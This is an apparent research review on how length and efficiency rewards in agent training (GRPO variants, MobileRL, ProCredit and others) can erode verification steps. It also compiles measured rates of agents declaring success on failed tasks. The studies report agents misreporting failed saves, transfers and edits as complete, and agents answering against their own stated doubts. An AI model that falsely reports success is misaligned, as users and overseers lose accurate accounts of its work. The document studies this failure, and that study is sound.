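This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any agent. It assumes that saves fail independently, that attempts differ only in the check, and that the grader catches every failed save. It leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, GRPO's limits on each update, and small differences from averaging over tokens. Larger groups weaken the effect because they are more likely to contain a failure. With 16 attempts per group, half of which include the check, 66% of groups have no failures, and the average advantage of checking is −0.58.

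Researchers who train models to write shorter solutions to mathematics problems have found the same effect. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) show that the normalised advantage in a group of correct answers does not depend on the strength of the length penalty. When they trained with this normalisation, accuracy fell sharply. Their main method subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation.

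Subtracting an average also makes the advantages in a group sum to zero, so when nearly all attempts succeed, some successful ones must get negative advantages. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group with 15 correct answers out of 16, where correct answers of above-average length can get negative advantages. As a remedy, it sets the penalty low enough that a correct answer of average length normally has an advantage of at least zero, though this can still fail when every answer is correct.

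In *Think Twice*, a report on two small language models, Vollmer (2026) found that a length reward began to punish long correct solutions once more than two thirds of a group had passed. He fixed this with a one-line clamp. But if a clamp only keeps successful attempts from scoring below zero, skipping the check still earns more. In a spreadsheet group without failures, attempts with the check would get 0 and the others would get +1.

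Failures in a group can distort the comparison too. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out that failed attempts lower the group's average reward, so the formula compares a correct answer's length with a baseline shorter than the typical correct answer, which makes the length term harsher. But the lower average also increases the credit for being correct, and in the spreadsheet group with one failure, the attempts with the check still end up positive, at +0.36. Groups without failures discourage the check more in this example.

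### Does success gating protect the check?

Xu and colleagues say their adjustment favours short successful paths "without sacrificing the success rate". Since a slow success always earns more than a quick failure, the agent should shorten its attempts only where it can safely.

Arora and Zanette make this argument mathematically. Their length penalty is always smaller than the reward for a correct answer, so every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. They then consider an idealised model that can learn any distribution over a fixed set of responses, which includes at least one correct response to each problem. The model that earns the most under the length penalty still answers every problem correctly, and the penalty only affects which correct responses it gives.

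The guarantee works because a given answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. In LibreOffice, however, the same 10 actions can save the file on one attempt and fail on the next, depending on when the dialog opens. With a 5% error rate and MobileRL's formula at full strength, an agent that never checks receives an average reward of 0.95, while an agent that always checks and always succeeds receives 0.83. So although success gating never rewards a failed attempt more than a successful one, an agent that maximises average reward in this case would skip the checks and accept the failures.

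The protection also covers only errors that the grader detects. If the grader detects half of the failed saves, the break-even error rates for a perfect check double, and MobileRL's rises from 16.7% to 33%. If the grading software saves the file itself, as happens in some OSWorld tasks, a failed save doesn't reduce the reward, but every step spent checking for one does.

During training, MobileGUI-RL grades each attempt with a vision-language model that reads the instruction and the last few screenshots. After a failed save, those screenshots could still show the new value in the sheet, and the grader might accept the attempt. If the agent reopened the file, the screenshots would show the old value. An agent that found the error but could not repair it might therefore lose a reward that it would have received without checking.

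Even with a perfect grader, training penalizes a skipped check only if the error occurs in the sampled attempts. If a save fails once in 500 attempts, a group of 16 attempts without checks contains no failure 97% of the time. The training signal also doesn't depend on how much a failure harms the user. A failed save earns zero whether the file is a shopping list or a payroll file.

### Changing which groups count

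Two known changes to GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, are directly relevant to the normalisation problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how all three methods handle the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO drops groups in which all rewards are the same.

Leaving out the division restores the preference in the raw reward. In the worked example, the average advantage of checking rises from −0.75 to +0.017. The check's advantage is still negative in groups without failures, but only −0.008, compared with +0.117 in a group with one failure. Developers can again reduce the pressure against checks by lowering α, the strength of the length penalty.

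Dropping groups with identical rewards helps only if the software compares the rewards before adding the length penalty. Once the penalty is added, successful attempts of different lengths have different rewards, so their group stays in. Shi and colleagues, for example, remove only groups in which every attempt fails.

Kim and colleagues apply the filter to the raw rewards. Their agent makes eight attempts at each coding task, and the software discards any group in which all eight pass or all eight fail. Successful attempts in the remaining groups lose reward according to how much the model wrote:

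R = 1 − α × ln(n / N), for n greater than N

Here n is the number of tokens the model generated, including its reasoning and commands, and N is the number it can generate without penalty, so a check that keeps n within N is not penalized. The output of a test or command does not count towards n, so a check that needs only a short command adds few tokens to n even when it returns a long result.

In the spreadsheet example, the filter would remove the 81% of groups without failures. In the other 19%, attempts with the check have an average advantage of +0.37, so training would reinforce the check instead of discouraging it. However, most attempts would no longer contribute to training. Kim and colleagues largely avoid this problem by generating tasks that the current agent solves about half the time, so few groups have identical outcomes. A developer who kept training a reliable GUI agent on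 easy tasks would have to discard much more.

The length penalty still applies in groups that the filter keeps. Suppose half of the attempts in a group fail because the agent misread the instruction, equally often with and without the check. The filter keeps this group, and shorter successful attempts still get a higher advantage than longer ones. With α = 0.1, however, a success without the check has an advantage only about 0.03 higher than a success with it, compared with a difference of 2 in a group without failures.

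FrogNano is one example of a training recipe that included a length penalty but did not eliminate checks. On the same tasks, the share of its runs with a verification action, such as running a test, rose from 53.4% before training to 94.3% after. Kim and colleagues introduced the length penalty only in the third of five rounds and did not train a version without the filter, so we can't tell from the increase what the filter contributed. A check also helps a coding agent more than it helps the spreadsheet agent, because a failing test often shows what to fix.

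Both changes work only while some attempts still include the check. GRPO trains the agent on the attempts it samples. If all eight skip the check, an attempt whose save fails gets a lower advantage, but the agent gets no example of a check catching the failure.

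## Training experiments on length pressure, and counts of checks

The most direct test of these calculations would be to train the same GUI agent with and without an efficiency reward, then count its checks and its silent failures. Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no study that does this, but some experiments vary the pressure towards short attempts and measure success and length, and others track how often an agent checks its work over the course of training. Nearly all of these agents write code, run commands or play games instead of operating a screen, so the results apply to GUI agents only by analogy.

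### Training with and without a discount

*ProCredit* provides the clearest comparison. Its agents complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate through code. At the end of each attempt, unit tests inspect the apps to decide whether it succeeded. During training, the software also runs these tests after every turn, and the turn earns half of any increase in the share that pass. A successful attempt earns a further reward of 1 at the end.

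One part of a turn's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every turn of delay. A second part compares whole attempts and is not discounted. The team trained agents with γ = 0.95 and with no discount (γ = 1).

One of the paper's examples shows how this affects a check. The user asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off the other two alarms. The agent moves the alarm, switches off the gym alarm, and declares the task done while the work alarm is still on. Rereading the list of alarms would have revealed this silent failure.

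Without a discount, rereading the list when everything is in order earns a credit of 1, the same as declaring the task done at once. If the agent finds the work alarm and switches it off, rereading earns 1.17, while declaring the task done would have earned 0. With γ = 0.95, a reread that finds nothing earns 0.95 and one that leads to the repair earns 1.06. Based on this part of the credit alone, rereading is then worthwhile only if the agent misses an alarm in more than about 4.5% of attempts.

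*ProCredit* proves a general rule for the size of this length penalty. If an attempt includes one extra turn that changes nothing in the apps, every later reward arrives one turn later and is multiplied by γ. The credit of every earlier turn therefore falls by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of those later rewards, or 5% of that value when γ = 0.95. A check in the middle of a task delays all the remaining rewards, while a check after the last edit delays only the final one.

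The discount strongly affected which attempts training favoured. The team collected 456 groups in which every attempt succeeded. With the discount, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups, depending on model size. When the team recalculated the credit for the same attempts without the discount, the share fell to 5% to 16%.

The agents' success rates changed too. The table shows the share of 168 test tasks that agents completed, averaged over three training runs for each setting. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

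| Where the discount of 0.95 applied | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| Only groups in which every attempt succeeded | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| Nowhere | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Removing the discount raised completion by 3 points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 13.5 at 35B. The 4B gain is uncertain because the discounted 4B agents differed from one another by about as much. The pattern was similar with GiGPO, another method for assigning credit to individual turns. Removing the discount made almost no difference at 4B, but it raised completion by 5.5 points at 9B and 17 at 35B.

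The middle row of the table matters for checks because, under GRPO, the strongest signal against checks can come from groups without failures. For the two larger models, discounting only these groups lowered completion by about 4.5 points, and discounting all the other groups as well lowered it by a further 5 to 9 points. The experiment doesn't test the effect of GRPO's normalisation, though, because the discounted part of the credit isn't divided by the standard deviation.

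### Which turns disappeared

Agents trained with the discount also took fewer turns per attempt than agents trained with ordinary GRPO, 9% fewer at 4B and 20% fewer at 9B. Without the discount, attempts were about as long as GRPO's. The next table breaks the change down by task difficulty, which the team judged by how often GRPO's agents completed each task. Each cell gives the figure without the discount, then with it.

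| Tasks | Turns, 4B | Success, 4B | Turns, 9B | Success, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3% → 92.6% | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2% → 88.6% |
| Medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8% → 69.0% | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7% → 64.8% |
| Hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2% → 17.9% | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4% → 9.8% |

The losses were largest on medium and hard tasks, and the 9B agent's success on hard tasks fell by half. According to *ProCredit*, success barely changes on easy tasks because they already need few turns, which leaves little to remove. The figures only partly support this, since the discount shortened attempts at easy tasks by about 15% at both model sizes, roughly as much as at medium ones, and the 9B agent's success on easy tasks fell by almost seven points.

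The most interesting result for checks is that the 4B agent used about three fewer turns per attempt on easy tasks, with almost no loss of success. Some of the dropped turns may have been wasted, and others may have been checks of work that was already correct. Length and success alone can't distinguish the two, and the team didn't sort turns into edits, searches and checks.

An agent also has less reason to check its work in AppWorld than on a desktop. AppWorld's environments are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same effect, whereas a save on a desktop sometimes fails because a dialog opens late. A check in AppWorld can catch the agent's own mistakes, such as a forgotten alarm, but there are no intermittent program failures to catch.

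### A bonus for using fewer rounds

An efficiency reward can also do damage on tasks outside the training set. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a Linux security task and compared four rewards. The agent has up to 20 rounds, each consisting of one call to the model and any commands the model issues. The basic reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. One variant adds a bonus of 1 − H/20 for a success in round H, so a success in round 5 gets a total reward of 1.75 and one in round 15 gets 1.25. As in MobileRL, failed attempts get no bonus.

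After 1,000 training steps, the agent with the basic reward succeeded in 83% of runs on tasks held out from training, and the agent with the round bonus succeeded in 75%. An agent trained with a different efficiency term, based on the time that the model and its commands took, succeeded in 87%. Adding the round bonus to this reward lowered success to 79%, also a drop of 8 points.

Each figure comes from 100 runs of a single trained agent, and the standard error of each difference is about 5.5 points, so either drop could be due to chance. Both comparisons show the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

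The bonus made agents faster and did no visible harm at first. At the best checkpoint for each reward, agents trained with the bonus succeeded within five rounds in 80% of runs, compared with 50% for agents trained with the basic reward. Their success rates within 20 rounds were about equal. Success on the held-out tasks then fell under all four rewards, while success in training stayed high. Normann and colleagues think the bonus made this worse by rewarding a shortcut. Agents trained with it often tried a familiar method in the first round, before seeing any evidence that it would work on the current machine.

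Looking for evidence before choosing a method is not a verification step, because the agent has not yet done anything to check. But the mechanism would also apply to checks. If saves nearly always work in the training applications, an agent can stop checking them without losing any reward, and it will keep skipping those checks in an application where saves fail.

The comparison can't show that developers should base the efficiency reward on time instead of rounds, because the round bonus can add as much as 1 to the reward and the time term at most 0.1. The researchers fixed both weights in advance and didn't vary them. Their training method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the time term's smaller weight meant weaker pressure.

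### Penalties for calling tools

Researchers who train models to use search engines and calculators face a similar problem. A model may call a tool for everything, even for sums it could do unaided, and each call takes time and costs money. An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the model's reward for each call.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform penalty can teach a model to avoid tools even when it needs them. When only a few attempts at a hard question succeed, and those attempts used tools, a strong penalty weakens the very examples the model should learn from. Their remedy makes the penalty depend on difficulty. They multiply an attempt's reward by

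d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of attempts at the question that failed, c is the number of tool calls in the attempt, c_min is the smallest number among the correct attempts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If three quarters of the attempts fail, extra calls can reduce a correct attempt's reward by at most a quarter. If every attempt succeeds, they can remove nearly all of it. The researchers also run at least two of the 16 attempts at each question without tools, to show whether the tools were necessary.

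On nine benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, models trained this way made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls than models trained with GRPO, and their average scores were 7% to 10% higher. The method also changes how much weight individual words get in training, so the penalty may not explain all of these differences.

This design would protect GUI checks in difficult tasks but not in the tasks where silent failures are easiest to overlook. A save that fails once in 20 attempts is usually part of a task the agent completes, so d is close to zero and the penalty applies almost in full. If the grader wrongly marks the failed save as a success, d is even lower.

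### A case where fewer calls went with better answers

Efficiency rewards don't always lower accuracy. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), by Zhou, Shi and colleagues, a model decides whether the figures and tables in a scientific paper support a claim. It can call tools that pick out a row or column of a table, convert a chart to text, or enlarge part of a figure. For each claim, training finds the correct attempt with the fewest calls and multiplies the reward of the other attempts by a factor that shrinks as they make more calls. If the fewest is one call, a correct attempt with two calls keeps 87% of the main reward and one with three keeps 71%.

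The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without this factor, leaving the rest of the reward unchanged. With the factor, calls per claim fell from 1.05 to 0.74 and the average response halved in length. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.2% on one benchmark and from 73.5% to 78.6% on the other. The fall in calls is more convincing because the test prompt encouraged tool use.

Tool calls can do harm in this task, which helps explain the result. A misread chart gives the model wrong numbers. The untrained model found the relevant evidence in tables in 87% of cases when its prompt offered it the tools, and in 93% when it only looked at the image. The factor also compares attempts only with a correct one. If every correct attempt at a claim used a tool, the standard is at least one call, so the reward doesn't push the model towards using none.

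A reward of this form would do less to preserve GUI checks than the tool calls in ToolSciVer because, as with MobileRL's reward, the attempt used as the standard has usually skipped the check. In ToolSciVer, the model needs evidence from tool calls to answer, so skipping a necessary call tends to produce a wrong answer and lose the reward, whereas a GUI agent that skips a check loses the reward only when something has gone wrong.

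### Coding agents that ran fewer tests

None of these experiments counted checks. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) counted them for coding agents, which usually check their work by running a test. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, going through the same 1,058 tasks twice. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its fix passed the task's hidden tests and 0 otherwise, regardless of the attempt's length.

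With ordinary GRPO, the agent ran an average of 2.87 tests per attempt at the start of the first pass and 1.58 at the start of the second, a fall of 45%. For a second agent, which also received written hints about repair strategies during training, the average fell from 3.16 to 1.78. A third agent had a dedicated testing tool and reminders to use it during the second pass. Its average fell the most, by 57%, from 2.83 to 1.21.

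Checks can therefore become rarer without an explicit efficiency reward. The researchers trained each agent only once and say the counts don't establish a cause, but several explanations are plausible.

One possible explanation for the fall in testing is the step limit. Training capped attempts at 60 turns. Under ordinary GRPO they averaged 52, so many must have been close to the limit, and skipping tests was one way to finish in time. The researchers allowed 150 turns when they evaluated the finished agents, partly to leave room for verification. If the limit did cause the fall, these runs had some length pressure even though the reward didn't include any.

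Some of the fall may also be harmless. An agent whose first repair is correct needs only one test run, while an agent that keeps making mistakes runs a test after each new repair. An average of 1.21 test runs could mean that nearly every attempt included one, or that half included none and the rest two or three. Researchers would need the share of attempts with no test run to tell these apart.

By contrast, FrogNano, the Microsoft coding agent whose reward did include a length penalty, increased its share of runs with a verification action from 53% to 94%. That share is a different measure from the earlier count of tests per attempt. Even so, whether a reward contains a length term isn't enough to predict how an agent's checks will change.

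The choice of training tasks can also affect how often an agent corrects itself. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs that used the same starting coding model and method but took their tasks from different sources. The agent's turns, tool calls and self-corrections all increased during one run and decreased during the other. A developer who added an efficiency reward and changed the training tasks at the same time couldn't tell which change had reduced the agent's checks.

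### Moving the test into a tool

Tang and colleagues also tried to reverse the decline by changing the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and feedback. A second AI model read the agent's attempts, found that it was skipping tests despite the reminders, and rewrote the tool that prepares a repair for submission. The new version runs the related tests automatically. If any fail, the harness reports the failures and reminds the agent to look at them before submitting.

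In a trial on 46 tasks, automatic testing raised the share of successful attempts by 6.3% relative to the old harness. The final harness, which included several other changes, beat the version without the second round of improvements by 2.6 points across three benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.3). That interval accounts for variation from the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs, and the gain reflects the combined effect of all the changes, not automatic testing alone.

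The model doesn't seem to have learned to do without the new tools. When the researchers removed them at evaluation, its scores fell by 5 to 8 points, to about the level of a model trained with the original harness and the same kind of hints. A GUI equivalent might be a save command that closes the file, reopens it and shows the agent the result in one step. The agent would not need to decide to check, and an efficiency reward that counts steps would not penalize the check.

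One proposal shows how training can work against a useful check. The second model suggested a reminder for the agent to compare its repair with the task's requirements and name anything it had not checked. In its trial, the reminder raised the success rate by 2.7% but lowered the share of attempts that training could learn from by 7%. That share excludes attempts that ran out of room and groups whose remaining attempts all succeeded or all failed. The researchers rejected the reminder because their rule required that neither figure fall. They kept a later version, which also let the agent see the lines it had changed and improved both figures.

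### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

An agent may skip a check because it wrongly believes the work is finished, or it may know the question is still open and stop anyway. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, separated these cases by making agents write down, before each action, what they thought was still possible.

In one of their tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. After lifting two of four cups without finding it, the agent might write that cups 2 and 4 are still possible. It can then lift another cup or name an answer. Because the rules of each game are built into the simulator, the researchers could calculate exactly which answers were still consistent with the evidence. They tested three models that accept images, using cup games, other puzzles and simulated household tasks.

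The untrained models often stopped early even when they had expressed uncertainty. The prompt told them to answer only when the evidence identified the answer. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had just written down several possible answers, it still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Training with GRPO on the final result didn't reduce early answers. The models answered too early in 69%, 86% and 85% of all attempts before training, and in 72%, 89% and 85% after. An outcome reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a justified answer, and a guess between two cups is right half the time. The study's outcome reward includes a discount for time, however, so these results don't cleanly show what happens without length pressure.

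The researchers then replaced the outcome reward with one based on what the evidence allowed at each turn. If two cups were left, naming either of them scored about −7, even if the guess was right, and lifting another cup scored about 0. Looking once more after the evidence was sufficient reduced the score only slightly. The trained models answered on at most 2.2% of the turns where they had insufficient evidence and had named several possibilities. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on average across the three models and three benchmarks. On the games they had trained on, the models took about 8 steps per attempt, up from between 2 and 3.

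Most of the gain came from gathering evidence for longer before answering. The trained models' steps were no more informative than before training, and their answers were no more accurate when based on the same amount of evidence. So the untrained models could already gather the evidence but stopped too soon.

Asking the agents to check worked less well. Sin and colleagues used a harness to reject the agent's first answer in every attempt and ask once whether its evidence was enough. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on the household tasks but by no more than 2 on the other benchmarks. In the cup game and two similar games, the models gathered more evidence after only 2% to 17% of these questions and otherwise repeated their answer. The coding agent that ignored its testing reminders behaved similarly.

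The study also gives a reason not to judge an agent by how many checks it makes. One of the trained models sometimes took a further step after settling on an answer, usually to test that answer. In the cup game, it lifted the cup it had named in 46 of 48 such steps. These were verification steps, but they seldom helped. When the model had settled on a wrong answer, it gave the same answer after the extra step in 66% of cases, often because it misread what it saw. A GUI agent could likewise reopen a file, misread the old value as the new one, and report that the save had worked.

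The agents in these tasks were looking for an answer they did not yet have, whereas an agent doing office work has an obvious reason to think it has finished once it has pressed Save. The study shows that a model can act against its own stated doubts, but it does not show how often GUI agents have such doubts when they declare a task done.

### The missing GUI experiment

For GUI agents, the closest results are about the length of attempts. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) describes a training method that favours short successful attempts and compares it with REAL, a method without this preference. The comparison uses only tasks on which all the agents had the same outcome, so that differences in success don't distort it. Successful attempts took 8.19 steps on average with the new method and 9.13 with REAL. Failed attempts were also about 10% shorter with the new method.

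The paper takes the shorter successes as a sign of fewer redundant interactions, which is reasonable, since the untrained model needed almost 20 steps for the same tasks. But the agent would also save 0.94 steps if it stopped making a two-step check in just under half of its tasks. Comparing only attempts with the same outcome cannot distinguish these explanations, because a check that prevented a failure would have changed the outcome.

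Other GUI comparisons leave the same gap. The ablations of MobileRL and MobileGUI-RL report success without counting checks. An ablation in *ToolCUA* removes both the length term and a term for choosing suitable tools, so the effect of the length term alone is unknown. Sun and colleagues train a model to decide what to check and when to stop, but it is a grader that inspects the machine after the acting agent has finished.

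Pressure to keep attempts short can shorten them, and in AppWorld it removed turns that the agents needed. Coding agents can cut their test runs by more than half during training even when the reward has no length term. An efficiency reward would therefore plausibly reduce a GUI agent's checks, particularly where each check takes several clicks and seldom finds anything.

The training experiments don't show that the turns agents drop under length pressure are checks, or that dropping them leads to more silent failures. The coding results make the link harder to prove, because checks may become rare for other reasons. If a phone agent trained with a length penalty never reopens a file, the penalty may have removed the check, but the agent might also have stopped checking under a plain outcome reward, or never learned to check.

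A fairly simple experiment could settle this. Researchers could train the same GUI agent several times, with the length penalty at zero, low and full strength, while keeping the tasks and a generous step limit the same. In some tasks, saves or settings would fail at a known rate, so that checks have errors to catch. For each attempt, the researchers would record whether the agent checked its work, whether the saved result was correct, and what the agent told the user.

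To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in silent failures from 5% to 8%, the experiment would need about 1,050 attempts from each of the two agents. That is about nine passes through AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and more if attempts at the same task tend to fail together. A benchmark score from three passes could easily fail to show a change of this size, even if the grader detected every failed save.

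## Observed rates of agents reporting success on failed tasks

The 5% and 8% in that example are shares of all attempts. Published rates of silent failure are usually much higher, partly because researchers often divide by a smaller total, either failed attempts or attempts in which the agent claimed success.

### One set of failures, four rates

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) searched recorded attempts from two benchmarks for silent failures, neither of which involves a screen. In tau2-bench, the agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a program compares the final records with the correct ones. The other benchmark is AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps used in the discounting experiments.

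Some AppWorld agents end by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their language. Of the 1,879 failed attempts with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". These agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani left out two other agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, even if they had failed.

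The 9,876 tau2-bench attempts came from eight newer model families, and 1,730 of them failed. Advani sorted the closing messages by wording, counting "successfully" as a claim of success and "I cannot" as an admission of failure. By this method, the agents claimed success in 616 of the failed attempts (35.6%), admitted failure in 753 (43.5%), and were unclear in the rest. Human labels agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

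Advani's counts also give rates for other denominators.

| Silent failures as a share of | AppWorld | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a clear claim or admission | 75.8% | 45.0% |
| All failures | 48.8% | 35.6% |
| All claims of success | 70.8% | about 7% |
| All attempts | 40.6% | 6.2% |

The table is based on the assumptions that AppWorld attempts with no status were failures, since Advani describes them as stopping partway, and that every successful tau2-bench attempt ended with a claim of success. As a share of failures, false success claims are less than one and a half times as common on AppWorld as on tau2-bench. As a share of all attempts, they are more than six times as common, because the newer models tested on tau2-bench failed far less often. The share of success claims that are false matters most to a user who has just read "done", because it is the chance that the message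 is wrong.

The share of failures that were silent varied widely between models. In tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that the latter model tended to reason that an action should have worked without checking whether it had. In AppWorld, silent failures made up 67% to 89% of failures with a status, depending on the model.

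The AppWorld rate also fell as tasks got harder, from 88.2% at the lowest difficulty level to 76.0% at the middle one and 70.1% at the highest. These percentages are shares of failures, so silent failures aren't necessarily more common on easy tasks overall, since agents may fail those tasks less often. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, so many seem to have stopped too soon. On hard tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls than those that admitted failure, 51 compared with 34.

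In AppWorld, the patterns that best predicted a silent failure were repeated reads, such as listing payment transactions several times, followed by a claim of success. More reads did not mean more checking, and an agent that reads an app's data but never changes it can appear careful in a log that counts only reads.

### What agents had read before a false report

A high rate of false success reports doesn't show that agents skip checks. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) records what agents had looked at before each false report. The agents used software tools rather than a screen. In the main task, an agent had to copy a file to a named storage site and confirm that it had arrived. The file takes time to arrive even when every command succeeds. Seven models made eight attempts each. A separate program checked the site every three seconds, and an attempt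 failed if the file had not arrived within 30 seconds.

Of the 56 attempts, 23 failed, and the agents reported 21 of those as complete. Those 21 attempts make up 91% of failures, 47% of success claims and 38% of all attempts.

| What the agent had read before a false report | Reports |
|---|---|
| The target site, which held nothing | 6 |
| The status of the transfer job, which showed only that the service had accepted it | 5 |
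| A transfer that did finish, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the folder instead of the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

Only one agent skipped the check. In nine cases the agent checked the wrong thing, and in six it looked in the right place, found nothing and reported success anyway.

In most of the five late transfers (four according to the paper's text), the agent must have reported success before the file arrived, since a single direct check of the site at the moment of the report would have missed only one of the 23 failures. The prompt didn't mention the 30-second deadline, so the agents couldn't have known that a transfer was late, but they could have seen that the file wasn't there yet.

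Counting verification steps would therefore have classified 20 of these 21 attempts as checked. In the spreadsheet task, an agent would make a similar mistake if it took the new figure on the screen as proof that the sheet had been saved. An efficiency reward could plausibly encourage quick checks like this without removing checks altogether, although Orzechowski and colleagues did not test this.

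The agents also had to delete a file from every site. They failed in 16 of 56 attempts and reported 12 of those failures as complete, each time after reading something back. Nine of the 16 failures would have passed even a direct check at the moment of the report, so a single well-chosen check isn't always enough.

In a further comparison on the copying task, one group of agents received the exact target, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until the file arrived or time ran out. Agents without these extra instructions failed in 23 of 56 attempts and reported all 23 as complete. Agents with them failed in 8 attempts and reported 6 of those as complete. These silent failures fell from 41% to 11% of all attempts, but the share of failures that were silent fell only from 100% to 75%.

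### Rates for agents that work through a screen

ParaGUI, which splits a task among several GUI agents working in parallel, has the highest rate of false success reports among GUI agents. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) reports that ParaGUI failed 125 benchmark tasks and declared success on 111 of them (89%). On the other 14, it openly gave up or ran out of budget.

The researchers reviewed each failed attempt by hand. They traced 53% of the 111 silent failures to a single agent's work in the interface and 30% to the planner, which divides up the task and combines the results. In one case, an agent recovered from a mistaken click and saved the file, but the contents were wrong. Reopening the file would have confirmed the save but would not have revealed the error unless the agent also compared the contents with the instruction.

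In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each of 519 tasks once on a normal site and once with a deliberately added fault that a competent user could work around, such as a temporary error or a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. They graded every attempt on the data stored by the site.

Six of their agents received the page's underlying code as text, so they were browser agents but not strictly GUI agents. With the changes in place, in 75% of these agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the runs these agents declared finished had failed. The classification doesn't require an explicit claim of success, so some of these agents may have mentioned a problem in their final message.

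Three other agents saw only screenshots. In 57% of their failures, the agent never declared the task finished, often because it kept repeating an action that did nothing. Silent failures therefore made up at most 43% of the total. An agent that gets stuck early never reaches the point where it could wrongly claim to have finished, so this lower share doesn't make the screenshot agents more reliable. They passed only 6% to 16% of the altered tasks, compared with 15% to 45% for the text-based agents.

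In the group of changes closest to a failed save, the site returned a success response but stored nothing. The correct reaction is to read the data again before finishing. The six text-based agents failed 70% of these runs (62% to 94% across models). Some of these runs would have failed anyway, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites.

On altered tasks that mainly required verification, the text-based agents passed between 20% and 41%, 25 to 39 percentage points lower than on the normal sites. Human participants, who did a smaller set of tasks, passed 85% on their first attempt, a drop of 10 points. So most people noticed that something was wrong and found a way around it, even though the task had not warned them.

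*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes the same behaviour on desktop software but does not measure how often it occurs. In several attempts, GUI agents worked through a plausible series of menus and reported success without checking the exported file or the saved state.

### How many failures would a final check catch?

A simple check would reveal some failures. *ComponentBench*, the set of short tests on individual interface components, classifies 11.6% of 8,864 failed attempts by five models as missing the final confirmation, such as a click on Apply, Save or OK. In a second analysis, an AI model read the logs of 2,752 failures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and put 20.0% of them in the same category.

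Both figures are approximate. The 11.6% comes from a program that assigns a likely cause to each type of component, then revises it if the log contains signs of a different one. A separate AI reviewer reread 20 example cases and changed the category of five. The missing confirmations account for about 2.4% of all attempts in the first analysis and roughly 5% to 6% in the second.

*ComponentBench* doesn't report how many of these agents believed they had finished, so the missing confirmations aren't a count of silent failures. The benchmark can also continue after an agent claims to be done. In one attempt, an agent had to arrange a column of cards to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, decided that the cards already matched, and spent all 20 steps repeating that the task was complete without moving a card. Looking again didn't help because the agent kept comparing the cards with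 the wrong order.

Human testers needed a median of two steps for these tasks, so a two-step check would double the length of a typical task. Under MobileRL's reward at full strength, even a perfect check on a two-step task would be worthwhile only if more than half of unchecked attempts failed.

Agents don't necessarily make good use of the extra room for checks in longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks, such as a travel expense claim that draws on receipts, bank records and an earlier report. The tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The best agent in the paper, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it often did much of the work without getting everything right.

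The paper names skipped verification as one of the main reasons for failure, but verification made up 9.8% of agent activity in its breakdown, almost as much as carrying out the task, at 10.1%. Recovering from errors and repairing them together took less than 7%. The agents may have checked the wrong things or failed to act on what they found. The step limit doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since the best agent used an average of about 103 steps per task out of a possible 500.

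A final check would help most with the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that require an exact format or final state. It would help less when an agent guessed when it should have asked the user, or missed an email that changed the request partway through the task.

Ambiguous instructions cause a similar problem. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the original OSWorld tasks. One task was to make Times New Roman the default font. An agent changed the default for the open document, but the grader required the change for all documents. In another task, an agent added a comment to a slide when the grader required a speaker note. Both agents had made the change they intended, so a check would have confirmed it.

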